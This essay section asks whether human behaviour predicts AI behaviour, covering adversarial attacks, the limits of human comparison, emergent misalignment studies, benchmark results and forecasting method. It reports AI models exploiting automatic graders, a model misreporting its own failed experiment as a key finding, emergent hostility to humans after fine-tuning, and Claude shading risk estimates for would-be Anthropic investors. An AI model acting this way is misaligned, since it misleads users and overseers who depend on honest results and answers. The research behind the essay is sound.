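Garcia argues that strange errors show that AI systems work by a different mechanism from people, and that human behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what they will do. Altered photographs, losing Go positions, glitch tokens and miscounted letters all seem to support this argument, but to very different degrees, because some of these failures appear only when an attacker looks for them, while others turn up in normal use.

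### Whether people are immune or only harder to attack

The argument starts from the claim that models fail where people do not, and its defenders can point to a large gap. Given enough time, people can name the object in pictures that almost always fool an ordinary network. A Go novice can learn from a short explanation how to stop an attack that kept beating KataGo after repeated retraining.

Sceptics reply that nobody has searched for human weaknesses with the tools used on neural networks. Gaziv and colleagues tested people and a robust network with attacks designed without access to the network's weights or people's brains. Fooling people took image changes only about twice as large as fooling the network.

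Outside vision, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to an optimised attack on people. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program decided whether each square would pay. It wanted people to pick one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not simply pay them more for the target. The attack took three steps:

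1. Train a network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done the task with no one steering them.
2. Train the attacking program by trial and error to steer this imitation towards the target.
3. Use the program on 157 new people, with the imitation network keeping track of each person's choices.

People chose the target square on 70% of trials, though equal rewards for the two squares would suggest 50%. In simulations, the program tended to place rewards on the target when the person was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

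This attack required only a model that predicted people's choices well, without access to anyone's brain, so it counts against the idea that people are immune. But someone who sticks with the square that has brought rewards is responding sensibly to misleading evidence, whereas the right answer is still visible in an adversarially altered photograph. The same method also steered a simple learning algorithm to the target 73% of the time, so the weakness may come from learning by reward in general.

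The reason people are harder to fool matters less to a forecaster than to a psychologist. An attacker can copy a model and test it millions of times, but can't do that to a bank clerk. If a bank replaces the clerk with a model and expects the model to be as hard to fool, that forecast can be wrong even if the clerk's brain has just as many weaknesses.

Calling a failure non-human also requires knowing how people actually behave. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. A critic who didn't know the human results could easily have listed this as an alien failure, since the model knows the story of Noah and still misses the wrong name.

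### What a different error says about the mechanism

Some people draw strong conclusions from a single successful attack. The blog post *epistemology and adversarial attacks* (2022) holds that an attack "completely invalidates" a machine-learning method in many parts of natural science, because it shows that the model isn't doing what its users expect. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls good performance on ordinary photographs a façade. Scientists have reason to worry, because a model can score well on familiar data while measuring the wrong property.

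Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning behind such conclusions. A model that has an ability should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the ability. They compare this to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor may suspect that the student memorised the answers. How much confidence the tutor should lose in the student's arithmetic depends on whether anything else could explain the bad results.

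For language models, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes three other kinds of explanation:

- **The test demands something extra.** In one study, people seemed better than models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
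- **The model has too little computation.** One experimental model can repeat an internal processing step as often as its users choose. Asked what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
- **Another process interferes.** A small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still spoiled its results on new sums until further training removed them.

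Each of these can cause an error that no person would make, even when the model has the ability. The persona account's explanation, that the model portrays a human-like character badly, is of the same type. An unfamiliar input, such as a glitch token the model never saw in training, can also cause such an error.

These explanations need their own evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues compare models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, but Datta and colleagues found correct counts inside the models, which suggests that interference also plays a part.

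A dispute over analogies shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacks an ability or struggles with another demand of the test. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when the experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One group of researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without tools. People have to count too, but this seems easier for them, perhaps because they can look back at the alphabet. Even if the reply is right, it is still a mistake to expect a model to handle the shuffled version as a person would.

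The best evidence for a difference in mechanism is a failure that remains after researchers have removed such obstacles. Firestone gives the example of convolutional networks that could not tell whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can learn similar tasks.

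Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, gives a reason to distrust such counts, because the human figure leaves out everything people saw before the experiment. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the brain may replay those views during sleep, so Buckner would count tens of thousands of training examples where common sense counts one. This makes it less fair to compare six examples with a million, but it does not explain why a million were too few for the network. Funke and colleagues later studied such visual reasoning and concluded that the brain's backward signals might not be necessary for it, contrary to earlier suggestions. The failure therefore shows a real difference between people and those particular networks, but it is less clear which part of the networks' design was responsible.

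The conclusion also depends on how finely one describes a mechanism. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly score badly on a benchmark that rates how "brain-like" a system's behaviour is, despite having a human brain. Networks that classified pictures by texture began to use shape when researchers trained them on pictures in which texture didn't help. How closely the same design's errors resembled people's depended on its training. A strange error is therefore evidence of some difference, which may lie in the input, the training or the way the system processes information.

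### Whether predictions can survive a different mechanism

Garcia's argument ends with the claim that human behaviour is an unreliable basis for predicting an AI that works by a different mechanism. Defenders of this claim can say that agreement between two systems is a reason to expect more agreement only if something they share produces it. Borji's two networks show the risk of assuming further agreement, since they agreed on most ordinary photographs but disagreed on altered ones.

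*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a hypothetical network that adds by a general method unlike the one people use. That network would still be competent at addition, whereas one that had only memorised a long list of sums would not. The paper uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a non-human method can't be general.

A person adds decimal digits in columns and a computer adds binary digits in circuits, yet a careful person's answers correctly predict the computer's for billions of sums. The same mechanism can also produce a mistake no person would make. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits, and in such a program 2,147,483,647 + 1 can come out as −2,147,483,648. This mistake reveals a real difference in mechanism, but it is no reason to doubt the computer's answer to 17 + 25.

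Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point about psychological explanations. People do not usually think that describing someone's neurons rules out explaining their behaviour by their beliefs. Likewise, a model can multiply matrices and also track what the characters in a story believe. They add that "it predicts the next token" fits anything the model might write, so we can't use it to predict any particular output. If we claim that a model can track beliefs, however, we can predict that it will pass other tests of the same ability.

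Explanations as general as next-token prediction forecast little, but more specific facts about a mechanism can forecast a great deal. Land and Bartolo used one such fact to list most of a model's glitch tokens in advance. Psychological explanations can also make definite predictions that turn out false. Sceptics say this happened when small changes to a story about beliefs made a model fail.

The last premise is too strong in the form Garcia's argument needs. A difference in mechanism makes predictions from human behaviour unreliable under conditions where nobody has checked that humans and the AI agree, but it does not invalidate agreement that researchers have already measured on the kind of task in question.

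### Why it matters how someone found the failure

Suppose a forecaster is 50% confident that the human comparison works for some system in ordinary use, and then learns that the system has made an alien error. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence as

a / (a + b),

where a is the probability of seeing such a failure if the comparison works, and b is the probability of seeing it if the comparison does not. (The starting odds are even, so they cancel.) The likelihoods in the table are illustrative, not measured.

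| How the failure came to light | a | b | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised search | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| Unselected everyday inputs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% |

A strong search will probably find a failure whether or not the human comparison works, so finding one barely changes the forecaster's view. A non-human error on an everyday input is five times as likely if the comparison does not work, so it should change the forecaster's view a lot, even if it looks much less dramatic than a panda labelled "gibbon".

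More attacks of the same kind add little evidence, because once one attack has worked on a network, similar attacks will very probably work too. If ten successful attacks were independent, they would lower the forecaster's confidence to 37%. A strong search that found nothing would be much more informative. If b is 0.99 instead of 1, the probabilities of an unsuccessful search are 0.05 and 0.01, and such a search would raise the forecaster's confidence to 83%.

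Evidence often falls between the two rows. Jones and Steinhardt made their programming prompts misleading on purpose, but a programmer might well give Codex a file that contains an unfinished function. That makes the fall in Codex's accuracy more relevant to ordinary use than an attack computed from a network's weights. The "cranberry" mistake needed no computation, although the reporter was looking for a mistake.

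### When something does the searching

The 49% figure applies to ordinary use. For someone who has to defend a system, a single successful attack can be decisive. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million, and people send it a million requests a day. Ordinary users will get such an answer about once every ten days. An attacker who finds one request that works can send it as often as they like and share it with others. The average failure rate is then a poor guide to the harm, and so is a forecast based on how a person would handle typical requests.

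Training can search for failures without anyone intending it, because developers often reward a model for answers that score well with an automatic grader. Suppose the score is q + e, where q is the answer's real quality and e is the grader's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's errors then average zero on ordinary answers. But if training favours the best-scoring of 1,000 answers, its score will average about 4.6, and half of that, 2.3, will be error. A forecaster who had compared the grader with human judges on typical answers would have missed this, because selecting for high scores also selects for the grader's mistakes. If the grader is a neural network with adversarial weaknesses, its errors could be much larger than the normal distribution implies.

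Human grading is only a partial solution. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that it is slow and expensive, and that human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own. The experiment with the two squares gives some support to the second point, since searching a model of people revealed a weakness in people themselves.

Human behaviour still helps somewhat in predicting what this kind of training will produce. Buckner observes that people exploit badly designed rewards too. In the video game Fallout 4, players earned a little experience by building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player, and some did it for twelve hours, until statues filled an abandoned town. A forecaster who knew this could have guessed that a program rewarded for points would pursue points at the expense of the game. But a program may exploit an error in its grader that no person could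 perceive. Players exploit rules they can see, so a forecaster can't use their behaviour to predict what that error will be.

### What people notice and collect

Even without an attacker, the failures that reach the public are selected. The 0.1 and 0.5 in the table are roughly the chances of at least one alien failure in 100 everyday tasks if such failures occur once in 1,000 tasks (the comparison works) or seven times in 1,000 (it does not). If users instead carry out 10,000 tasks and share the strangest result, they will almost certainly have an alien failure to share in either case, so the shared example is almost no evidence about whether the comparison works. The number of failures would still be informative, at about 10 if the comparison works and 70 if it does not, but a screenshot of one failure does not include that number.

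People also draw broad conclusions from memorable examples. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that language models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. One user took such mistakes to show that AI was "still at the point of pure regurgitation". Grzankowski and colleagues compare them to the mistakes people make on the question about Moses, where they also answer too quickly from a familiar pattern, but concede that people may be less vulnerable to this riddle. Because the altered riddle was chosen to trigger a familiar answer, it can't show how often models ignore the wording of a question.

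Selection also favours the human comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", dismissing an ability because it does not look human. Fluent text encourages anthropomorphism. A model trained on human writing produces human-sounding sentences whether or not human psychology predicts what it does next, much as an optimised search finds failures whether or not the comparison works. If a human-sounding reply is certain when the comparison works and 95% likely when it does not, seeing one raises a forecaster's confidence in the comparison from 50% to only 51%.

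People make so many kinds of error that it is also easy to find one that resembles an AI failure after the fact. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel with language models that state plausible but invented facts, though they only suggest it. The parallel would be stronger evidence if someone used the human results to predict which false facts a model will invent, and then tested those predictions.

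Some of researchers' choices have a similar effect. Zhou and Firestone's way of counting made people's agreement with the network look higher than the average did, and Studdiford and Lupyan highlighted the model that best fitted their human results. The comparison of people with Gemini 3 Pro on office documents was less exposed to either kind of selection because it reported the successes and failures of both on the same questions. A collection of only Gemini's mistakes would have left out the nearly equal number of questions that only Gemini answered correctly.

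## Judging in advance when the human comparison will hold

A manager deciding whether to give a model a new task has to judge before seeing how it fails. Most people base that judgment on what they know about other people, for instance that someone who does one task well can probably do a similar one. Several experiments have tested how well this reasoning works for language models.

### What people conclude from a single answer

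Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people in an online survey to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The 16,347 questions came from 79 standard tests, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

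When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's minds, they ran the survey in stages and trained BERT, a small language model, to pick promising pairs for the next stage. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. People's revisions were fairly regular. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, BERT correctly classified them about 81% of the time.

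The models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. For example, people who saw a model solve a problem about household spending became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B solved the spending problem and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked the positions of players in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the results. If b is the probability that a person gives to a correct answer, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

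y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The constant α sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. The score suits a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong if α = 1, and a user who wants to be 99% sure if α = 99. The researchers used BERT's estimate of people's beliefs for b, and divided the average score by the highest possible score.

| Model | User relies on it at 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
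|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do more harm where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so this ranking is not very reliable.

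The low scores at 99% are more informative than the ranking. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.5 at any threshold, since b and 1 − b would both be 0.5. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that, on those questions, people gave the models on average a little over a 60% chance of being right.

This survey asked only about language models, and people might be just as bad at judging strangers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* reports a 2025 laboratory experiment in which participants predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately than they predicted an AI's. The paper uses the term "self-projection" for people's tendency to expect the AI to choose as they would. It also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people assume a language model will struggle with whatever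 people find hard.

### Human difficulty as a guide

That assumption is partly right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined several families of language models in *Nature* in 2024 and found that questions people find easy are also easier for the models. But even for the larger models with more post-training, no level of difficulty was low enough to be safe, because the models still made mistakes on easy questions and people checking the answers did not reliably catch them. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, concludes that human supervision is not the solution, because people trust the models too much.

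Human judgments of difficulty can rank questions correctly for a model and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often it will fail. Suppose a model fails 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while a person fails 0.1% and 40%. The person's sense of difficulty puts the questions in the right order, but anyone who relied on the human failure rate and left the easy ones unchecked would get 50 times as many errors as expected.

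*SciPredict* (2026) provides newer evidence that the ranking is useful. People and models forecast the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and rated their confidence and the difficulty of each forecast. The models were more accurate on the questions that people rated as easier. The models' own ratings of difficulty and confidence were a poor guide to when they were right.

### A result that specialists did not expect

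Before publishing, Betley's group tested whether other researchers could have predicted emergent misalignment. It showed researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, a member of the group, says in a passage quoted by *on emergent misalignment* that the researchers found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mentions of Hitler.

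Mixing the real outcomes with invented ones was sensible, because asking about a single strange result would have hinted that it had happened. But a surprise rating is harder to score than a probability, since it means little unless we also know how surprising the respondents found the outcomes that did not occur.

Once the result was public, some people said it was obvious. One commentator, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which was correct but too vague to earn much credit. Another admitted expecting something narrower, such as a general loss of ability and a habit of volunteering to hack things.

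The survey measured what researchers expected, which may differ from what human psychology implies. The commentary argues that people sometimes do things because they are wrong, and that secretly sabotaging someone's code is an example, while writing insecure code for a class is not. A forecaster who started from this could have predicted both the hostility and its absence in the control, but the commentary's author admits that they would not have done so. Human psychology offers so many patterns that it is hard to choose the right one before seeing the result.

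### Strong mathematics and weaker office work

AI systems settled famous mathematical problems in 2026. An OpenAI model solved a longstanding problem of Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). The article also reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and 88% on the fourth and hardest. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier earlier in the year.

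The same kind of system does less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from work at the research group Epoch AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

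A careless junior researcher could make that mistake too, but it would be odd in someone so strong at mathematics, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average in one would, on average, be two above average in the other, which is better than about 98% of people. A forecaster who applied this to a model that solves open mathematical problems would expect it to plan an experiment better than almost anyone.

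Epoch's choice of tasks explains some of the shortfall. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. When a test leaves out tasks that models can already do, models will tend to fail at the ones that remain.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives success rates for a wider range of work. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so the time a person needs is still some guide to difficulty. The kind of work made a larger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

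Inventing a method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

These weaknesses are also becoming harder to notice. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* observes that the newest models' uneven abilities no longer show up as simple errors, so the unevenness is harder to describe. A user who sees no miscounted letters may wrongly conclude that the model has no unusual weaknesses.

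### Predicting from the training objective

A forecaster can also start from the tasks that shaped a system. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends less on buried food. Someone who knew only how each bird feeds could have predicted this.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, which learn by predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is common in such text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to matter too, but less. They predicted these effects even in tasks with one correct answer, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

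"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

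The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, common or likely version | Accuracy, rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a sequence of words in reverse order | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

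Bayes' rule shows how a likely answer can displace the right one. For a coded text c and a possible answer s,

P(s | c) ∝ P(s) × P(c | s).

A perfect decoder gives P(c | s) = 0 to every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how likely each answer was beforehand. A model that shifts letters imperfectly is less certain, so how common a word is can affect its answer. Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a more common one by 50 to 1, but ordinary text favours the common word by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 20 to 1 for the wrong word. If the model shifted letters better, so that they favoured the right word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 for the right word.

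The human comparison predicts some of this, since a person who decodes hastily may also write a familiar word in place of an odd one. But a person who can count 13 places along the alphabet can also count 12, so the comparison gives no reason to expect GPT-4 to do much worse on one shift than the other.

McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction and left later training for future work. In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was likely text. We would expect this from the calculation if reasoning strengthens the evidence from the letters without removing the preference for likely text.

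A forecaster who considered only next-word prediction would now make serious mistakes. They would expect the proof of an open problem to be among the least likely texts and the hardest to produce, because nobody has written it down. To predict the mathematical results of 2026, they would also have to consider later training, and perhaps expect models to do best where developers can check and reward answers automatically. That expectation fits Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. It fits OpenAI's figures less well, because agents usually failed at the code for running models, even though developers can test code automatically too.

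Neither method works everywhere, so a forecaster needs a way to choose between them for each new question. The experiments suggest five possible signs, all with exceptions.

### Whether people produce similar material

The human comparison should work better on inputs like those people produce and respond to every day. Borji's two image networks were right about most ordinary photographs, as people are, and disagreed sharply on altered ones. For language models, the results from *Embers of Autoregression* suggest considering how likely the expected answer is, as well as the question. Accuracy was 38 percentage points higher for likely answers than for unlikely ones in decoding the cipher, and 44 points higher in reversing words. In encoding, it was 10 points higher for likely inputs than for unlikely ones.

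However, AI agents can behave unlike people even when the material is familiar. ShellBench, a test based on more than ten million real interactions with AI agents, gives agents everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, far more often than parents do.

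### Whether a step has no human counterpart

A language model converts text into entries from a fixed vocabulary before processing it. Human readers don't do this, and the step causes glitch tokens. The difference is a useful sign that the human comparison may fail, because a forecaster can examine the step separately, as Land and Bartolo did when they used embeddings to find most of a model's glitch tokens.

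The sign should count against a human-anchored prediction only when the unfamiliar step removes something the task needs. Tokenization hides the spelling of "strawberry", for example, but it doesn't hide what a model needs to judge whether soup on a table will get colder. Since all text passes through the tokenizer, taking the sign literally would rule out every human-anchored prediction about a language model, yet Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and a model struggled with many of the same kinds of everyday reasoning.

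People can also easily suspect the wrong step. For example, KataGo's convolutional network turned out not to be the cause of its failure to recognise rings of stones.

### Whether someone searched for the input

KataGo's record against people was good evidence of how it would do against another person, but very poor evidence of how it would do against a program trained to beat it.

However, a search can also find inputs that affect both people and models. Gaziv and colleagues searched for image changes that would fool a robust network, and most of these changes fooled people too. Models can also behave unpredictably when no one has searched for a failure. Betley's group found emergent misalignment by accident. They had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project, noticed that these models rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values, and decided to check whether this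 was true.

The sign is harder to read when the search happens during training. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If training caused this, an ordinary request can trigger behaviour that an optimizer found.

### Whether the forecast concerns attitude or execution

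The persona account implies that human psychology should predict an assistant's aims better than its accuracy. The strongest evidence for this is the insecure-code experiment, in which whether the user had asked for the insecure code changed how hostile the model became, just as it would change our opinion of a programmer. But nothing about a knowledgeable character would lead anyone to predict that it thinks 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

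*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Models learned the narrow task they were trained on before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping the training early prevented the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. The training examples suggest the same character whether training stops early or late, so a forecast based on character alone would miss this difference.

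The count of 2 in 12 may depend on the training data and on how the researchers defined consistency, since Vetter and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in four models with 27 billion weights or fewer. Even so, the sign gives a forecaster a reason to expect a change of attitude in some direction, but little idea of whether a particular model will change at all.

### Whether the model is about as able as people

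People's errors can predict a model's errors only if the model makes some. In the study of garden-path sentences, the models that had trouble where people do were mostly of intermediate ability. In more capable models, human difficulty can stop predicting which problems the model will solve. FrontierMath's fourth tier is meant to be the hardest, but Claude Fable 5 did about as well on it as on the first three.

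Equal ability does not guarantee similar errors, though. People and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally accurate on office documents but failed on largely different questions. Errors can be similar even when ability is unequal, as on the ARC puzzles, where the errors of the two configurations that beat people were the hardest to tell apart from human errors. A forecaster also has to measure ability on the task being forecast. A model's mathematics score would have been a misleading guide to whether it was at a human level in Epoch's office.

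### A new case

In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans describes a small experiment in which his team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned investing in Google or OpenAI. None of the five signs comes from this experiment.

Most of the signs suggest that the human comparison will hold here. People often ask each other such questions, no known step in the model hides information the answer needs, and nobody needed an optimizer to find the wording. The forecast is about loyalty, which is an attitude. The sign about ability is hard to apply because nobody knows the correct probability. A forecaster who trusted the comparison would imagine an Anthropic employee talking to a possible investor and expect the employee to play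 down the risk. Claude's estimates moved in that direction.

The experiment also counts against a simpler human explanation, that Claude tells investors what they want to hear. If that were the reason, Claude's estimates for Google and OpenAI should have dropped too.

But this forecast comes after the result, when it is easy to find a human comparison that fits. A forecaster who reasons from Claude's training might say that Claude has seen Anthropic's name mostly in favourable contexts, so the name alone makes an optimistic answer more likely. Both explanations fit what Evans's team found, but two further versions of the question would distinguish between them.

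| What the user mentions | If Claude acts like a loyal employee | If Claude responds to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a school essay about Anthropic, with no plan to invest | Little or no change | Lower estimate |
| Investing in "the company that made you", without naming it | Lower estimate | Little or no change |

A model could do both, so the result could be mixed. The forecasts would still be more useful than the story about the employee, because either forecast could be shown to be wrong.

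### A fair test

To find out whether the signs work, researchers would need many such cases and forecasts written down beforehand. A test could run as follows:

1. Choose the cases by a fixed rule, such as every tenth task in a collection, so that strange results do not get in because they are strange.
2. Give one team the results of people who did each task, and give another team a description of the model's training. Each team writes down a probability for every outcome.
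3. Ask a third group, which has not seen the forecasts, to judge each case on the five signs.
4. Run the experiments and score the forecasts.

The people and the models need to be tested under comparable conditions. If only the people had the practice trials and attention checks that *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions, the first team would be basing its forecast on the wrong human results.

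The scoring rule should reward honest forecasts, but the one in Vafa and colleagues' survey does not. With α = 1, a forecaster who believes an outcome is 70% likely and reports a probability of b has an expected score of 0.7b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.4b. This is highest at b = 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. The Brier score, (b − y)², avoids this problem. Lower scores are better, and the same forecaster's expected score is 0.7(1 − b)² + 0.3b², which is lowest at b = 0.7.

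A convincing answer would take many cases. Suppose the team using human results always gives its favoured outcome a 70% chance and is right 70% of the time, while the rival team always gives 50%. Their average Brier scores would be 0.21 and 0.25. The difference between their scores on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it would take about 84 independent cases for the average advantage of 0.04 to reach twice its standard error.

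Testing a sign takes more cases, because it means checking whether the human comparison has a larger advantage when the sign is favourable than when it is not. If the sign is favourable in half of the cases, detecting a difference of 0.04 in that advantage between the two halves takes about four times as many cases, or roughly 340. Hundreds of questions put to one model would not be enough, because a single quirk of that model could determine the results of many of them.

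A third team could forecast from the model's internal activity. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activity on the test questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. If the third team won easily, the signs would matter mainly to people without access to the weights, including most users of commercial models.

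Researchers would also have to repeat the test as models change. Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 came out within about a year of each other, and a forecaster who had correctly judged that Opus 4.5 was worse than human experts at FrontierMath's hardest problems would have needed a new judgement for Claude Fable 5.
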